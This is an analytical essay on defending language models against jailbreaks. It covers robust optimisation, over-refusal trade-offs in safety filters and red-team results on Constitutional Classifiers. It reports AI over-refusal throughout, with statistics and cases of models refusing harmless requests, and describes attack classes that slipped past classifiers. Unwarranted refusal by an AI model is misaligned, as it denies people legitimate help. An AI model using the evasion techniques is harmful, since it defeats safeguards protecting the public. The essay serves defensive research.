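$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge0}\;k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)]\le\tau+k\,W(P,\hat P) \;\text{ for every } P$$

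If the true distribution is within $r$ of the log, the failure rate is at most $\tau + kr$. This bound holds for every $r$ at once, whereas a robust guarantee covers only the radius chosen in advance.

Consider again model A, trained against role-plays, and model B, trained against translations, where every change of attack type counts as a distance of 1. With a target failure rate of 2.5%, A can exceed the target by 77.5 percentage points per unit of distance and B by only 18.3, so the developer picks B. A target of 1.5% rules out B, which fails on 1.9% of the logged mix, so the developer has to pick A even though it is far more fragile. A stricter target on past attacks can therefore lead the developer to a model that is less protected against new ones.

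Long and colleagues stress that robust satisficing isn't just a looser form of robust optimization. In one of their examples, ten depots can each face demand for up to 100 units, and stock costs 1 per unit in advance and 2 in an emergency. If the uncertainty set limits total demand to 100, robust optimization orders nothing in advance. Wherever the planner puts stock, the demand could all occur at another depot, so the best guaranteed cost is 200. With a target cost of 200, robust satisficing orders 20 units for every depot.

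| Demand | Cost of ordering nothing | Cost of ordering 20 for each depot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at one depot, inside the set | 200 | 360 |
| 20 at every depot, outside the set | 400 | 200 |
| 100 at every depot, far outside | 2,000 | 1,800 |

The planner gives up some protection in the worst case inside the set to get more protection outside it. This exchange makes more sense the less one trusts the set, and for jailbreaks there is little reason to trust it.

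### How far outside is a prompt?

Both methods need a measure of distance, so the earlier problems with distances between prompts return in a slightly different form. A crate can be half a kilogram too heavy, but the smallest edit to a prompt is one token, which can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. If distance counts edits and the loss never exceeds 1, then $k = 1$ works for every model that meets its target on unedited requests, because the bound reaches 1 after a single edit. The bound is therefore useful only if $k$ is much smaller.

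The Wasserstein bound for erase-and-check, derived earlier, has the form of a robust satisficing guarantee. With $d=20$ and a filter that misses 8% of plain requests, the target is 8% and the rate is 4.8 percentage points per added token. But a paraphrase is at an infinite distance, so the bound doesn't limit its success.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) replaces the distance with a score for how surprising an outcome is, given a forecast. The score can be asymmetric and need not obey the triangle inequality. Past data are used to set a threshold for ordinary scores. If a developer scores 999 held-out harmful prompts and takes the 990th smallest score as the threshold, the next prompt has at least a 99% chance of scoring no higher.

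For prompts, the score could be their improbability under a generator like Hu and colleagues'. The 99% figure depends on the new prompt being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails as soon as attackers change their behaviour. An improbable prompt can also be easy to write. For example, a request in a rare language would get a high score, but anyone with a translation program can write it.

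Measuring distance by the attacker's effort, as described earlier, avoids that mistake. For repeated attempts, the obvious unit is one attempt. If no attempt has more than a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is at most $0.1\% \times N$, even if the attempts depend on each other. The rate $k$ is then 0.1 percentage points per attempt. The 0.1% limit must also hold for attempts that the attacker writes after reading earlier refusals, which is where an adaptive attacker would break it.

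For other attacks, the unit could be minutes of work. If a translation takes five minutes and raises the failure rate from a target of 2.5% to 80%, $k$ is at least 15.5 percentage points per minute. That is a poor result, but a developer with only a certificate for the wrong set would not know about it. A published jailbreak takes almost no time to copy, so if it works, no reasonable $k$ is large enough, and the developer has to add it to the set and train against it.

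Developers could estimate $k$ by giving testers increasing amounts of time and recording how often they succeed. The steepest rise above the target would be a lower bound on the true rate, because a more skilled attacker might succeed sooner.

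## Over-refusal as the price of protection

When a developer adds an attack to the training set, the model learns to refuse prompts like it, and some harmless prompts are like it too. The worst-case objective gives the developer no reason to avoid this. If $L$ measures harm alone, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{z\in\mathcal{U}} \; L(\theta,z)$$

A model that refuses everything does no harm, and harm can't be negative, so this model minimizes worst-case harm over every uncertainty set. It remains optimal even if the set is misspecified, because it does no harm outside the set either. To get a useful model, the trainer has to add something to the objective, and that addition determines how much over-refusal the trainer accepts.

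### A penalty or a limit

Let $H(\theta)$ be the worst-case harm and $\theta_0$ the weights of the original model. One repair is to penalise the new model for drifting from the original on harmless prompts:

$$\min_\theta \; H(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{harmless}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a KL penalty to harmless prompts only, which leaves the model free to change its answers to harmful ones. Its reward puts safety first for harmful prompts, but for harmless ones a high safety score can't make up for a useless answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model to keep its original answers to harmless prompts even while an attack perturbs its internal states.

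The weight $\beta$ sets how much drift counts relative to harm. Suppose the original model refuses each harmless prompt one time in 1,000, and attacks succeed against it 90% of the time. A model that always refuses, with refusals worded as the original's are, has a divergence of $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. Its total is $6.9\beta$, compared with 0.9 for the original model, so refusing everything scores better than leaving the model unchanged when $\beta$ is below about 0.13. The penalty also treats the original model's refusals as correct, so it counts a model that stops refusing harmless prompts as having drifted.

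The other repair is to limit harm and minimise $R(\theta)$, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses:

$$\min_\theta \; R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\theta)\le h$$

Here the trainer sets a limit $h$ on harm and accepts however much over-refusal is needed to meet it. A solution always exists because refusing everything satisfies any limit, but if $h$ is low enough, that may be the only solution.

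If over-refusal itself is the penalty and the trade-off curve is convex, every limit corresponds to some weight on harm, equal to the slope of the curve at that limit. But fixing the weight and fixing the limit lead to different results when the attacker gets stronger.

### What a stronger attacker costs

Suppose a filter gives every prompt a score for harm. The scores follow $N(0,1)$ for harmless prompts and $N(4,1)$ for harmful ones. The filter refuses every prompt that scores above a threshold and must let through at most 1% of harmful prompts. One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so the threshold can be at most $4-2.33=1.67$. At that threshold, the filter also refuses about 4.7% of harmless prompts.

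If an attacker can lower the score of a harmful prompt by $a$, the threshold has to fall by $a$ as well. The share of harmless prompts refused becomes

$$R = 1-\Phi(1.67-a)$$

A trainer could instead fix the weight on harm. At the original threshold, stopping one more percentage point of harmful prompts costs 3.7 points of harmless refusals at the margin. Minimising harmless refusals plus 3.7 times the share of harmful prompts that pass therefore gives the same threshold when there is no attack, but different ones afterwards:

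| Score reduction | Limit of 1%: harmless refused | Fixed weight: harmless refused | Fixed weight: harmful passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 63% | 36% | 4.9% |

With the limit, harmless users bear the whole cost of the stronger attack. With the fixed weight, the trainer also lets more harm through.

As the threshold falls, refusals of harmless prompts rise at an increasing rate, because the threshold starts in the thin upper tail of the harmless scores and moves towards the middle, where most of them are. Lowering it by the first half unit adds about 7 percentage points of refusals, and the next half unit adds 13. The rate stops increasing once the filter refuses half of all harmless prompts, because the scores become sparser again below the mean.

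A score that better separates harmful from harmless prompts lowers the refusal rate at every attack strength. If harmful prompts average 5 instead of 4, the refusal rates under the 1% limit are 0.4%, 1.5%, 4.7% and 25%, so one extra unit of separation exactly offsets one unit of attack. A stricter limit raises the refusal rate. With an average of 4 and no attack, a limit of 0.1% means refusing 18% of harmless prompts, and a limit of 0.01% means refusing 39%. A limit of zero means refusing everything, because a normal distribution has no lowest value.

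Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the general theorem for filters that check an AI agent's actions. If the distribution of cases and the information about each one are fixed, every miss rate has a lowest possible rate of wrongful blocking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks the cases whose observed features are most probable under harmful use relative to harmless use. Combining several filters can't do better if they all use the same information. Better information never raises the minimum and may lower it. Ray also proves that if attackers can give harmful cases any score that harmless cases can receive, a filter must block everything to let no harmful case through.

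Ray's method for restoring a guarantee against an attacker is cruder than the calculation above. It takes the largest increase in misses the attack could cause at any threshold and subtracts it from the limit. If the attacker can lower a score by 1, that increase is 38 percentage points, so the method can't certify a 1% limit. The trainer in the example can meet that limit by refusing 25% of harmless prompts, but only if the trainer knows how far the attacker can move a score.

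### Three causes of over-refusal

A high refusal rate can result from an attack set that overlaps with harmless requests. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and no filter that uses only the text can tell them apart.

A model may also have learned surface cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes harmless features of harmful training prompts that the model comes to associate with refusal. Adding general harmless data to training improves some measures but can leave severe over-refusal on questions close in meaning to the harmful examples. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas's *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it could not give a discriminatory response.

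Finally, the limit on harm may be too low. In that case, the score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but the threshold is so strict that the filter refuses many harmless prompts to stop very few harmful ones.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Experts who see only the text can't separate the prompts either | Information about the user or purpose, or a narrower attack set |
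| Surface cues | Refusals disappear when the wording changes but the request doesn't | Harmless training examples that contain the same cues |
| Limit too low | A higher threshold restores many harmless answers and admits few harmful ones | A less strict limit |

Researchers can first check the threshold by looking at error rates across all thresholds. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) did this for filters that screen instructions to robots. The filters' thresholds came from chat prompts, so the researchers reset them using 71 harmless robot instructions. They also calculated each filter's AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. For one group of harmful instructions, the AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00, and the new thresholds fixed most of the problem. For another group, it was 0.74 to 0.96, and even with thresholds that flagged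 9.9% of the harmless instructions, 13% to 62% of the harmful ones got through. Changing the thresholds couldn't solve that problem because the harmful and harmless instructions had overlapping scores.

A filter with a high AUROC can still refuse many harmless prompts. In the worked example, the AUROC is 0.998 without an attack. When the attacker lowers scores by 2, it is still 0.92, but the filter then refuses 63% of harmless prompts.

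Repeated sampling can show whether refusals are concentrated on particular prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four answers to each of a set of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, with role-plays or hypothetical framings. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, fewer than one in 1,000 would have been refused all four times, but about 9% were. Researchers could reword those prompts one feature at a time to find out what triggers the refusals.

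A limit on missed harmful instructions can also be too low for the amount of data. Ray calibrated 23 automated judges on 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions, using half to set the threshold and the other half to test it. With a 5% limit, the method made every judge block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to, because certifying that limit this way takes at least 19 harmful instructions, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. With a 10% limit, one judge blocked 78% of harmless instructions and missed only 1.0% of harmful ones, so much of its over-refusal provided protection beyond what the limit required.

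### Calibration after adversarial training

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, tried to reduce over-refusal caused by adversarial training. They trained four small models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 128 prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. During training, an attack weakened the internal features that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and each model learned to refuse the harmful ones anyway.

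The calibration happens while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is a harmless look-alike. If the estimate is too high, the method moves the prompt's internal state towards the states of ordinary harmless prompts, by the smallest amount that brings the estimate down to a set value.

Yi and colleagues measured over-refusal on 130 OR-Bench prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them before any extra training. Three earlier kinds of latent adversarial training raised this to between 29.2% and 44.6%. Only the version with the highest refusal rate greatly weakened the strongest attack, cutting its success from 91.8% to 12.9%. The new method left attack success at 13.8% and refused 26.2% of the prompts, so it seems to give nearly the same protection with much less over-refusal.

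However, the paper's comparison with and without calibration gives a refusal rate of 36.2% for the same model, not 26.2%. If 36.2% is correct, the new method refuses more often than the earlier method (29.2%), although the published abstract reports an improvement over it. If 26.2% is correct, the new method refuses four fewer prompts out of 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Harmless look-alikes refused, without and with calibration | Success of the strongest attack, without and with calibration |
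|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% → 36.2% | 67.9% → 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.1% → 45.0% | 10.7% → 26.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 48.5% → 33.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Calibration reduced refusals in all three models. On Mistral, it also raised attack success by one percentage point for every 2.4 points of refusals removed, a trade-off that a trainer using the earlier weight of 3.7 would reject. On Gemma, refusals fell with no measured increase in attack success, so at least some of the over-refusal was avoidable. On Llama, attack success fell by 54 points, which is odd because moving prompts towards the harmless side should, if anything, help an attacker. That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The calibration and test prompts both came from OR-Bench, so the gains might be smaller on other harmless prompts.

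The study also found that before adversarial training, the model's internal states for look-alike prompts were close to those for ordinary harmless prompts, and that afterwards they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. The original model could already tell most look-alike prompts from harmful ones, so overlap between the two isn't the main cause of over-refusal. In terms of the worked example, training raised the scores of harmless prompts instead of just lowering the threshold.

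### A game with harmless prompts in it

Training data often contains few harmless prompts that are hard to recognise as harmless. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, had a second model write them. Their generator takes a text labelled harmful or harmless and rewrites it, often in another language, so that a filter will get the label wrong. If $y$ is the label and $\tilde x$ the rewritten text, the game is

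$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the filter, $p_\phi$ is the generator and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training. Mistakes on harmless text count too, so flagging everything is no longer optimal. A filter that gave harmless text no chance of being harmless would have an infinite loss.

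For a fixed filter, the generator's best response gives each text a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x)\exp(\text{loss}/\beta)$. Distributionally robust training with a KL set uses the same weighting, but with a fixed radius instead of a penalty. In both cases, text that has zero probability under $p_{\text{ref}}$ is never generated or given any weight.

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium and that, for a suitable $\beta$, alternating updates converge to it. The proof lets each player choose any probability distribution, which makes the objective convex for the filter and concave for the generator. This condition doesn't hold when the variables are the weights of neural networks. In practice, they generated eight rewrites per text, added the ones the filter misclassified to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch. Even a true equilibrium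 needn't have a low error rate, since it only means that neither player can improve alone. Each rewrite also keeps the label of the original text, so if rewriting makes a harmful text harmless, the filter is trained to flag a harmless text.

The resulting filter has only half a billion parameters, but its average F1 score over six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for the eight-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. On XSTest, the one benchmark of the six designed to measure over-refusal, the small filter scored 82.3 and LlamaGuard3 scored 88.4. F1 also doesn't distinguish between flagging harmless texts and missing harmful ones. A filter that flagged all 450 XSTest prompts, of which 200 are harmful, would still score 61.5. The experiment therefore shows that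 the game improves filters overall, but not that it reduces over-refusal.

### What the benchmarks can show

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts researchers choose. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences caused average refusal rates below 1% on ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, the same two defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points, from a starting rate of 12.22%. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have concluded that both defences caused almost no over-refusal.

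Harder prompts reveal more over-refusal. OR-Bench includes a subset of 1,000 difficult prompts, along with 600 toxic ones to identify models that comply with everything. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selects harmless prompts that lie near a model's boundary between answering and refusing. Average refusal rates were much higher on these prompts than on a general pool built with OR-Bench's method. The increase was sharp for Llama 2 models and smaller for DeepSeek-R1. Such a benchmark is good at finding failures, but its refusal rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

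Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Jordan compared automated judges with a search for stock phrases at the start of a reply. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by the search but 20.9% by the judges, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. Claude Opus 5's rate was 7.0% by the search and 11.5% by the judges, because its refusals were more conversational. A model can also do well on general suites and fail in one field, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it refused 91.7% of the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026).

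### Is the trade-off inherent?

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents in several ways and found that all the results lay close to one line, with safety falling as helpfulness rose ($R^2$ = 0.77). Training for both goals at once only moved the agent to another point on that line. But some of the models that supplied the training data scored well on both goals, often by gathering information and then giving the user clear options instead of acting themselves. A better solution therefore existed, but this kind of training failed to find it.

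Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of $-0.032$ between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, indistinguishable from zero. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B was worse on both, with 11.12% and 0.30%. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of toxic ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe.

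A comparison between models doesn't show that any one model can escape the trade-off, though. A filter that separates harmful from harmless prompts better than another can do better on both measures and still have to refuse more harmless prompts to stop more harmful ones. The toxic prompts in this test also weren't optimised against each model. Llama-3-8B looks almost perfectly safe on this test, but the strongest attack in Yi and colleagues' study succeeded against it 91.8% of the time.

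Better training can help a model separate harmless prompts from harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* rewards a model for exploring harmful readings of a prompt in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer. This made the model better at distinguishing ambiguous harmless prompts and reduced over-refusal. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) restricts safety training to selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. This gave a better combination of safety and general ability than changing the whole model, but the study measured performance on general tasks, not over-refusal.

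Two theorems from 2026 seem to support the pessimistic side, but their conditions still allow good filters. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study filters on the outputs of a model that they assume can produce every finite string. Under this assumption, they prove that a perfect filter, which never misses a forbidden output or stops a permitted one, is possible exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would turn it into the algorithm that doesn't exist.

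Infinitely many outputs may still be a negligible share of what the model produces. Amer and colleagues point out that some finite set of strings accounts for, say, 99.9% of all outputs. A filter could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would block every forbidden output and wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to build it. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of a perfect filter, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of wrongly blocked outputs in practice.

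*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* gives the other theorem. A model made of analytic functions can't exactly meet two different requirements on harmful and harmless inputs, though it can come close to both. Here the model must preserve good answers on harmless inputs, and on harmful inputs no small change may move it from refusing towards answering unless the change also affects how it interprets the harm. The theorem assumes that both kinds of input lie in one connected region where the relevant functions are analytic. In a network with ReLUs, or one that sends different inputs through different components, harmful and harmless inputs may lie in separate regions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

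Ray's theorem is more useful for deciding how much over-refusal is avoidable. For a given score, the trade-off is unavoidable whenever the two distributions overlap, and a developer who already uses the best rule can only trade one kind of error for the other. A better score can reduce both, and the experiments suggest that current models have room to improve. When a toxicologist and a poisoner would word a request identically, better reading of the text can't help, so the trade-off remains until the filter gets other information.

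Some filters cause over-refusal without adding protection. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) applied a small toxicity classifier to answers about biology. The classifier blocked 4.4% of one model's legitimate answers and 7.7% of another's, but was no more likely to block answers with dangerous uses than harmless ones. Making the classifier stricter would increase over-refusal without singling out the dangerous answers.

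### When a high price is worth paying

Suppose a wrongly refused request costs $c$ and a harmful answer costs $C$. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, refusing is better when

$$pC > (1-p)c$$

Ray derives the same rule for cases in which blocking one action doesn't affect what happens next. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal, the model should refuse when $p$ is above about 0.1%. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold drops to about one in a million.

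How strict the limit should be also depends on how many wrongful refusals it causes for each harmful answer it stops. Suppose that 100 of every million requests on some subject are harmful, and use the score from the worked example, without an attack. A 1% limit causes about 47,000 wrongful refusals and stops 99 harmful answers, or roughly 480 refusals for each answer stopped. Tightening the limit to 0.1% causes another 134,000 refusals and stops only 0.9 more harmful answers on average, or about 149,000 more refusals for each additional answer stopped.

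For insults or bad advice, the second step is clearly not worth it. It could be worth it for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, if the answer made an attack more likely. $C$ should count only the harm the answer adds, and someone who could easily find the same information elsewhere gains little from the model.

The extra 134,000 refusals prevent much less harm from a persistent attacker than the calculation for single requests suggests. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed under the 1% limit and still succeeds 63% of the time under the 0.1% limit.

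The harm from refusals is uncertain too. Ray tested a filter on 949 runs of an agent. The filter blocked 78% of the agent's actions and cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell only from 25.4% to 18.0%, so counting blocked actions would have greatly overstated the harm. A count can also understate the harm because, as Amer and colleagues warn, a refusal may withhold information someone needs to recognise a danger or find a remedy. If a doctor can't get an answer about an overdose, for example, the patient may suffer.

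Developers can reduce the number of harmless requests refused by setting strict limits only on subjects where $C$ is very large. If such subjects make up 0.1% of harmless requests, a filter that refuses 63% of them affects about one harmless request in 1,600. The effect on the public as a whole is then small, but most of the refusals fall on people who work on those subjects, including researchers trying to prevent the same harms.

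## Second decisions: filters, escalation and fallback in deployed systems

So far, the loader has had to choose the number of crates without weighing them. With a scale, the loader can put all ten crates on the plane, weigh the load, and take one crate off if the total exceeds 1,050 kg. If each crate weighs between 90 and 110 kg, the worst loss is 1 unit, the same as for a loader who always leaves the tenth crate behind. But if the weights vary independently, the loader with the scale loses that unit on about one flight in 400 instead of on every flight.

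In robust optimization, recourse is a second decision made after some of the uncertainty has been resolved. Developers of language models also have recourse, since they can run a filter while a model answers, pass a suspicious request to a stronger filter or a weaker model, close an account, or retrain on an attack that worked.

### Two-stage problems

Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, extended robust optimization to decisions of this kind. The planner fixes $x$ in advance and chooses $y$ after seeing the data $z$:

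$$\min_x \; \max_{z\in\mathcal{U}} \; \min_{y\in\mathcal{Y}(x,z)} \; \ell(x,y,z)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}(x,z)$ is the set of second decisions still possible given $x$ and $z$. A fixed plan must use a single $y$ that works for every $z$. The adjustable problem's worst-case loss is never higher than the fixed plan's, because a planner who can wait can always ignore the new information and carry out the fixed plan.

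Finding the best second decision $y$ for every possible $z$ is usually intractable. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore restrict $y$ to a simple rule, $y = u + Vz$, and the planner chooses $u$ and $V$ in advance. A filter on a language model is also a rule that the developer sets before anyone uses the model, and what the filter does depends on the prompt.

The worst-case criterion can undervalue recourse. Suppose unloading a crate at the runway causes a delay worth 0.2 units. The worst loss with the scale is then 1.2 units, compared with 1 for always loading nine, so a loader following the criterion would not use the scale. Yet a loader who uses it loses an average of only 0.003 units per flight.

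### How much can waiting save?

Bertsimas and Goyal (2010), in *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization Problems*, compared the best fixed plan with the best fully adaptable one. Their problems have the form

$$\min \; c^\top x + d^\top y \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax + By \ge b, \quad x,y\ge 0$$

where $b$ lists the requirements, such as the demand at each depot, and costs can't be negative. The requirements and the second-stage prices $d$ may both be uncertain. Suppose the uncertainty set is symmetric, meaning that every point in it has a mirror image on the other side of a centre. Then the fixed plan's worst-case cost is at most four times that of the adaptable plan. If only the requirements are uncertain, it is at most twice as high. If the set is a hypercube, in which every quantity varies over its own range regardless of the others, the two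 costs are equal and waiting gains nothing.

The factor of two follows from the symmetry of the set around its centre $b_0$. The mirror image of any $b$ in the set is $2b_0-b$, and since requirements can't be negative, $b$ is never more than $2b_0$. Doubling what the adaptable plan does at $b_0$ therefore meets every requirement in the set. The doubled plan costs twice as much as the adaptable plan does at $b_0$, which is at most twice the adaptable plan's worst-case cost. If prices are uncertain as well, the same reasoning shows that no price is more than double its central value. The second-stage cost can then double again, which gives the factor of four.

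In a hypercube, one corner has every requirement and every price at its maximum. The adaptable plan's decision at that corner also meets all the smaller requirements, at no greater cost, so the planner can commit to it in advance.

Consider ten depots where each unit of stock costs 1 in advance and 2 in an emergency, as in the earlier example from Long and colleagues. The fixed plan has to cover the highest possible demand at each depot, which is 100 units under all three of the following sets:

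| What demand can do | Worst cost of the fixed plan | Worst cost if emergency orders can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100 at each depot (hypercube) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 at each depot, with deviations adding up to at most 50 (symmetric) | 1,000 | 600 |
| Anything from 0 to 100 at each depot, with a total of at most 100 (not symmetric) | 1,000 | 200 |

The ratio in the last row is 5. It grows with the number of depots and would be 50 with 100 depots. Waiting saves so much because the fixed plan must cover demand wherever it might appear, so it buys stock for 1,000 units of demand when at most 100 will come.

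These theorems are about linear problems, though they also allow whole-number decisions. They don't apply to language models, because doubling a model's weights doesn't make it cover twice as many attacks. They do suggest that recourse should help most when there are many possible attacks but each attacker uses only a few, and when the right response depends on which attack arrives. Even where recourse can't lower the worst-case loss, it may spare ordinary users from restrictions that are needed only against attacks.

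### What a developer can still decide after release

Training the model to refuse is the first decision. Because the trained model already bases its refusals on the prompt, a second decision is useful only if it uses information the model didn't use when deciding whether to refuse, or if it offers a milder response than refusing. That information could be the answer itself, a separate classifier's judgement or the user's earlier requests.

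| Recourse | What the developer knows by then | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the prompt | The prompt | Whether the model answers |
| Filter on the answer | The prompt and the answer so far | The rest of the answer |
| Escalation | That a cheap filter found the exchange suspicious | Which filter decides |
| Fallback | That a filter flagged the request | Which model answers |
| Account action | A pattern of requests | The user's later requests |
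| Retraining | An attack that worked | Later uses of that attack |

The decisions in the later rows are made with more information, but less is left to decide by then. For example, by the time a developer retrains a filter, someone has usually already obtained an answer that the filter should have blocked.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a widely tested example of filtering. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing which kinds of content are allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and which are not, such as recipes for mustard gas. Its Claude models then generated many prompts and answers of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers, and added a fixed set of harmless questions to reduce over-refusal.

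In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype, none of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

Anthropic tested a revised version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

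The 4.4% is an average over a fixed list, so it doesn't limit what a persistent attacker can do. Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the attacks. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal.

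The demonstration left out most of the recourse a company has in practice. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, and says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. Participants also had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. The demonstration was therefore a fair test of the filters, but it probably understates how well the whole defence would work.

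### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the earlier design and found two classes of attack that got through. One scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the other disguised the answer to look innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

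They then built three successors. The first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes. The second added a cascade, in which a classifier that uses less compute screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a stronger one. The third screens with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal states that the model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

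Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Traffic refused |
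|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and much effort.

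The table separates the effect of the second look from that of better classifiers. The rate of vulnerabilities halved when the classifier began to read the whole exchange, and stayed level when the researchers added the cascade. The level rate is expected, because a simple cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so it misses everything the first stage misses. If the second stage is unchanged, adding a screen in front of it can prevent wrongful refusals but can't catch more attacks.

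The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from switching to a newer second-stage classifier, which leaves about 2 for the screening. In the cascade, a screening model a third the size of the second stage ran on all traffic and the second stage ran on a tenth of it, which took about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The probe uses almost no compute, so the final system takes about 0.055 on the same scale, a further eightfold reduction. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a large Claude model.

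There is only weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the others. At the cascade's rate, testers would have expected 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about half the time. Even the halving of the earlier design's rate could be partly luck, because at that rate testers would have expected about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts and found two or fewer about one time in five. The cascade also reads the whole exchange, so its result supports the improvement, but the researchers had changed the rewards and half of the questions by then.

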